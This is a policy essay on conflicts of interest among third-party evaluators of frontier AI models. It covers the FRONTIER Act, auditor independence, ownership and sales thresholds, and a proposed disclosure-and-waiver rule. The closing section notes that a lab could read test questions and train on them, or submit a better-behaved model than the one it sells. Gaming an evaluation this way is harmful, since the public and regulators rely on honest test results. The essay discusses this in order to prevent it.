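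Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. The July version would require large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they follow their own safety plans. A developer could not hire an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other". It could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte formally joining, so the current wording may differ.

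This test covers much more than control. It sets no minimum stake and applies whether the auditor has an interest in the lab or the lab has one in the auditor. Scale AI therefore could not audit Meta, which owns 49% of Scale, and Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia could not audit Anthropic. But the bill doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether selling computing power to a lab would count. The clause also doesn't mention affiliates, so read literally, it would let a hyperscaler hold its shares in a lab through one subsidiary and audit the lab through another.

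The largest developers would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risks enough. Before granting a licence, a new Commerce Department official would have to find that the applicant had "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry", and would have to revoke the licence if a later change compromised that independence. The official would also write conflict-of-interest rules for the verification organisations and their subcontractors. California's 2025 bill SB 813 similarly proposed that the state approve private verifiers and check their independence from the industry.

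The audit and licensing standards are far apart, as Oracle's case shows. Oracle has no reported stake in Anthropic, so it could probably audit Anthropic, even though OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, may come to supply about half of Oracle's revenue. But Oracle would have little chance of getting a licence, because it probably could not show that it was independent of the AI industry.

The disclosure rules in the July text have an odd gap. A privately held lab would have to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years, but a listed lab would have to name only owners of 50% or more. Until OpenAI listed its shares, it would have to name Microsoft. Anthropic, which listed in November, would not have to name Amazon or Google. The drafters may have assumed that a listed company's other filings would cover smaller owners, but the section on principal shareholders in Anthropic's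 prospectus left out Amazon's and Google's non-voting stakes.

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would not have required evaluators to have a licence. Without licensing, a regulator has no obvious point at which to check an evaluator's ties before the evaluator starts work.

States may also set their own rules. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped them from adding new duties on third-party auditing, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. California could therefore adopt a stricter test of independence than Congress does.

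### What researchers on AI auditing propose

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a report led by the research institute AVERI, recommends that lead auditors own no shares directly in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the audit disclose any they hold. It also recommends that audit firms avoid depending on one client for a material share of their revenue, keep audits separate from consulting, and accept no payment that depends on an audit's result.

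Other fields often cap the share of revenue from one client at 10% or 15%, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that either figure would work for frontier AI because there are so few labs. If an evaluator works only for five labs and earns the same amount from each, every lab supplies 20% of the evaluator's revenue. To get each lab below 10%, the evaluator would have to earn more than half of its revenue elsewhere.

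Their report has authors from METR and Apollo Research, two model-testing organisations that such a limit would affect. The argument for a higher limit may still be right, but a regulator should check it independently.

Brundage and colleagues also worry about labs choosing and paying their own auditors, since an auditor may hope for repeat work even if its fee is fixed. They wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. Under the White House accord, the labs will instead hire their own auditors by the same date.

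### Which ties should count

A ban on owning any shares in a lab is easy to check, and nobody can avoid it by giving up voting rights or keeping a stake just below a threshold. The main objection is that it could catch people who hardly chose the investment, such as a tester whose pension fund owns Microsoft. Exempting diversified funds could avoid most of this problem. Former employees of a private lab could also have trouble complying if they cannot sell their shares quickly.

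Options, warrants and convertible notes should count in the same way, because they gain value when the shares do. At Anthropic's listing, a rule that counted only issued shares would have missed nearly half the value of Amazon's investment.

Sales to a lab are harder to write a rule for. Labs buy electricity, legal advice and office space as well as computing, so a rule that counted every sale would exclude a law firm that had once drafted a lease for a lab. But a rule that ignored sales would let Oracle evaluate OpenAI's models. The evidence on how Moody's treated its clients is a good reason to count only large sales.

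Resale should probably count as a conflict of interest whatever the amount, because a reseller can earn a fee on the purchase its report recommends. A company that resells every leading model gets paid whichever one the agency picks, so it has little reason to favor one if the fees are similar. But it would earn no fee if a safety test stopped the agency from buying any of them.

A hyperscaler that invests in a lab by giving it cloud credits normally gets shares or debt in return, and those would count as a financial tie anyway. An evaluator that receives free credits from a lab may want more next year, so the credits should count as income. Free access that the evaluator can use only for the test should be exempt. No evaluator can test a model without access, and making a nonprofit pay full price would mostly lead to fewer tests.

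### Thresholds, dates, rivals and disclosure

Fixed thresholds would make agencies more consistent than they are under the present rules. Case-by-case judgment lets an officer consider the purpose of the test, which can change the direction of the bias. A rule could combine the two by treating any tie above a threshold as a conflict unless a senior official waived it. An agency short of experts might grant waivers routinely, so it should have to publish its reasons.

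A rule on sales could set the limit at the lower of a dollar amount and a percentage of the evaluator's revenue. If those were $10 million a year and 5%, a testing firm with $20 million in revenue would have a conflict once a lab paid it more than $1 million. Amazon would have a conflict once a lab paid it more than $10 million. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about that much every eight hours.

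A long look-back makes more sense for people than for shares. A company that has sold its stake no longer gains from a good report, and GAO accepted in the second *Greenleaf* case that a complete break had ended the conflict. But an engineer who left a lab last month might be judging their own work. Brundage and colleagues support waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors. Because a long wait could exclude too many experts, they suggest that recent lab employees could instead work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks.

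Considering future financial ties is more important for the deals between companies. A rule that considered only past payments would miss Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI's data centres, which have yet to take effect.

A rule should also count ties to rival labs, because an evaluator can gain by failing a model that competes with one it has invested in. For a test of Claude, this would exclude only two more of the large companies compared earlier, AMD and Oracle, because both sell to OpenAI. It would be harsher on specialist firms, because a firm that earned most of its money from OpenAI could not test Claude either.

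Disclosing these ties to the agency should be uncontroversial. Even the modest minimum in the Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* includes signalling potential conflicts of interest. Publishing the ties is harder because the contracts contain trade secrets, such as chip prices. Publication still matters because the tested lab often has no right to protest the choice of evaluator, so outsiders may be the only ones who would challenge it. An agency could publish the type and approximate size of each tie and read the full contracts in private.

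### A two-sentence rule

These choices could produce a rule like this:

> An evaluator has an interest in a frontier lab if its corporate group includes the lab, lends to it, guarantees its debts or resells its models, or if either group owns or could acquire part of the other. It also has an interest if the lab gives the evaluator's group payments and free computing worth more than $10 million or 5% of that group's revenue, whichever is lower, in any year from two years before the evaluation to five years after it. An evaluator with an interest in the lab that made the model, or in a competing lab, must disclose the interest's terms and value to the agency. It may not choose the tests or judge the results unless the head of the agency publishes a waiver with reasons.

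Suppose the hyperscaler in the opening hypothetical holds a 14% non-voting stake in the lab whose model it would test. That stake almost certainly doesn't make the two companies affiliates under the FAR. Under the two-sentence rule, the hyperscaler has an interest in the lab and can't judge the model.

The result is the same if the company instead owns 14% of a rival, although the auditors' ban on investments would probably not apply. If it owns part of both labs, the officer doesn't have to work out whether the company would be too lenient or too harsh. Selling all its shares wouldn't be enough if the company still sold either lab more than $10 million of computing a year.

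Under the rule, an officer only has to establish that the hyperscaler has money at stake. The rule doesn't treat the hyperscaler and the lab as one company, since the two may also compete.

The hyperscaler could still lend engineers to run tests that the agency had chosen and report the raw scores. The ban on choosing tests matters because an evaluator can protect a lab by leaving out the area where its model is weakest. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, also considers independence in choosing which risks to test part of what makes outside evaluations legitimate. The division of work would not be perfectly clean, because the boundary between developing an evaluation and conducting it is sometimes blurred, as Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*. For example, an engineer who sees an odd result has to decide whether to look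 further.

The rule doesn't cover the testers' personal shareholdings, which would need a separate rule like the one for lead auditors. Someone would have to define what counts as a competing lab. But an agency wouldn't need to wait for Congress, because a contracting officer could write similar terms into an invitation to bid.

### Which evaluators would pass

Government staff would meet such a rule most easily. A criminal law already bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, with exceptions for some small holdings. A CAISI engineer with a large block of Anthropic shares therefore could not test Claude, but no equally clear rule stops Amazon from doing so.

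The government may not have enough of these people. A June 2026 executive order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). The order did not mention CAISI. A former White House staffer argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the administration lacks technical experts and is unlikely to produce a good safety standard soon.

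METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has said it doesn't take payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits from them. Whether it passed the rule would depend on how much of the free computing went beyond the tests. If its budget were $20 million, for example, $1.5 million of general-purpose credits from one lab would put it over the limit.

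Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior in models, has tested unreleased models from several labs. Brundage and colleagues note that contracts for such tests are usually confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether one lab supplies more than 5% of an evaluator's income. A single paid project could easily exceed that share at a small organisation. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* makes the same point about small assessors generally and calls their current funding unsustainable.

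Federally funded research centres, which include several national laboratories and centres run by MITRE and RAND, fit the rule better. The FAR has long required them to be free of organizational conflicts of interest and to disclose their affairs fully to the agency that sponsors them. Some still work closely with AI labs. Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, agreed in 2025 to run OpenAI's models on one of its supercomputers. The rule doesn't cover AI labs' customers, so Los Alamos could still test those models, although its scientists might be reluctant to criticise a tool they relied on.

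Large consultancies would often fail the rule. PwC became a reseller of ChatGPT's business version in 2024, so it could not evaluate OpenAI's models or any competitor's. A consultancy that only used a lab's models for its own work would pass, but many also earn fees from helping clients install them, and would want those models to do well.

Most security startups that test models would fail the rule too, because labs are often their main customers. One of them, Irregular, has done security testing for both OpenAI and Anthropic. If it earned a large share of its revenue from either, it could not evaluate a model from any frontier lab without a waiver.

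### Would too few evaluators remain?

One objection to this rule is that it would exclude most of the people who know how to do the work. An independent evaluator who never finds a dangerous flaw may be less useful than a biased one who finds it but understates it. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for testing them, which makes expertise especially important. Brundage and colleagues warn that many experts hold shares in frontier AI companies, and that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors.

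The rule partly avoids this problem by letting experts with conflicts help with the tests. An agency would still need independent experts to choose the tests and interpret the results, but far fewer than it would need to run the whole evaluation.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to independent testing. If testing cost $50 million a year for each of five labs, the $250 million total would be about 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter. The government could collect this as a fee from the labs and choose the evaluators itself, much as the regulator did in the Gujarat pollution experiment. Evaluators would then not depend on pleasing the labs they tested.

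Donations are another option, but they can also create conflicts. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large funding round. An evaluator that depended on a donor with Anthropic shares would be in a similar position to Moody's when it rated companies that its large shareholders had invested in. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that no evaluator depend on a single funder and that AI companies hold no seats on evaluators' boards. The first safeguard would also reduce conflicts involving donors.

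Finding people to do the evaluations would take longer. In a letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups requested mandatory audits, which would give new firms a reason to hire and train evaluators. Fathom, a group that supports FRONTIER, wants licensed verifiers to compete, with the government revoking the licences of those whose work proves unreliable. That could work well for faults that soon become public, but it would do less about a verifier that was too lenient on a rare danger, since many years could pass before anyone found out.

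The other solution is for government to run the evaluations itself. With only about five frontier labs, this could be faster and more independent than a new private market, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The argument is fairly convincing, because a few well-staffed teams could cover five companies. But government isn't always neutral towards a lab. After its dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic might reasonably object to testers who reported to that department. Labs would find it easier to trust a testing office that sat in a different department and published its methods.

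### Running the tests on an interested company's cloud

Even an evaluator with no ties to any lab has to run the model somewhere. The three big cloud companies that resell Claude all own shares in Anthropic. If the evaluator uses Anthropic's own service instead, its questions go directly to the company it is testing.

Whoever runs the computers used for a test might be able to read the questions, and a lab that knew them could train its next model to give the right answers. A lab could also submit a version of the model that behaves slightly better than the one it sells. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest putting distinctive data in the tests so that auditors can later check whether a model was trained on them. Finally, they suggest confirming that the tested system matches the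 one customers use.

An agency could keep the test questions from the cloud companies by running the model on its own machines, as it might for classified tests. The lab would then have to hand over the model's weights, its most valuable secret, and the agency would need a lot of expensive hardware. Many of the chips would probably come from Nvidia, which also invests in the labs, but a chip maker normally can't see what its customers run.

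For most tests, renting computing power from an interested cloud company is probably acceptable. The two-sentence rule allows it because the cloud company neither chooses the tests nor judges the results. The agency should pay the ordinary price, so that the evaluator doesn't rely on free computing. It could also repeat some tests on a second company's cloud. If Claude did much better on Amazon's cloud than on Microsoft's, the agency would know to investigate, though the comparison would not reveal a change Anthropic had made to both copies.
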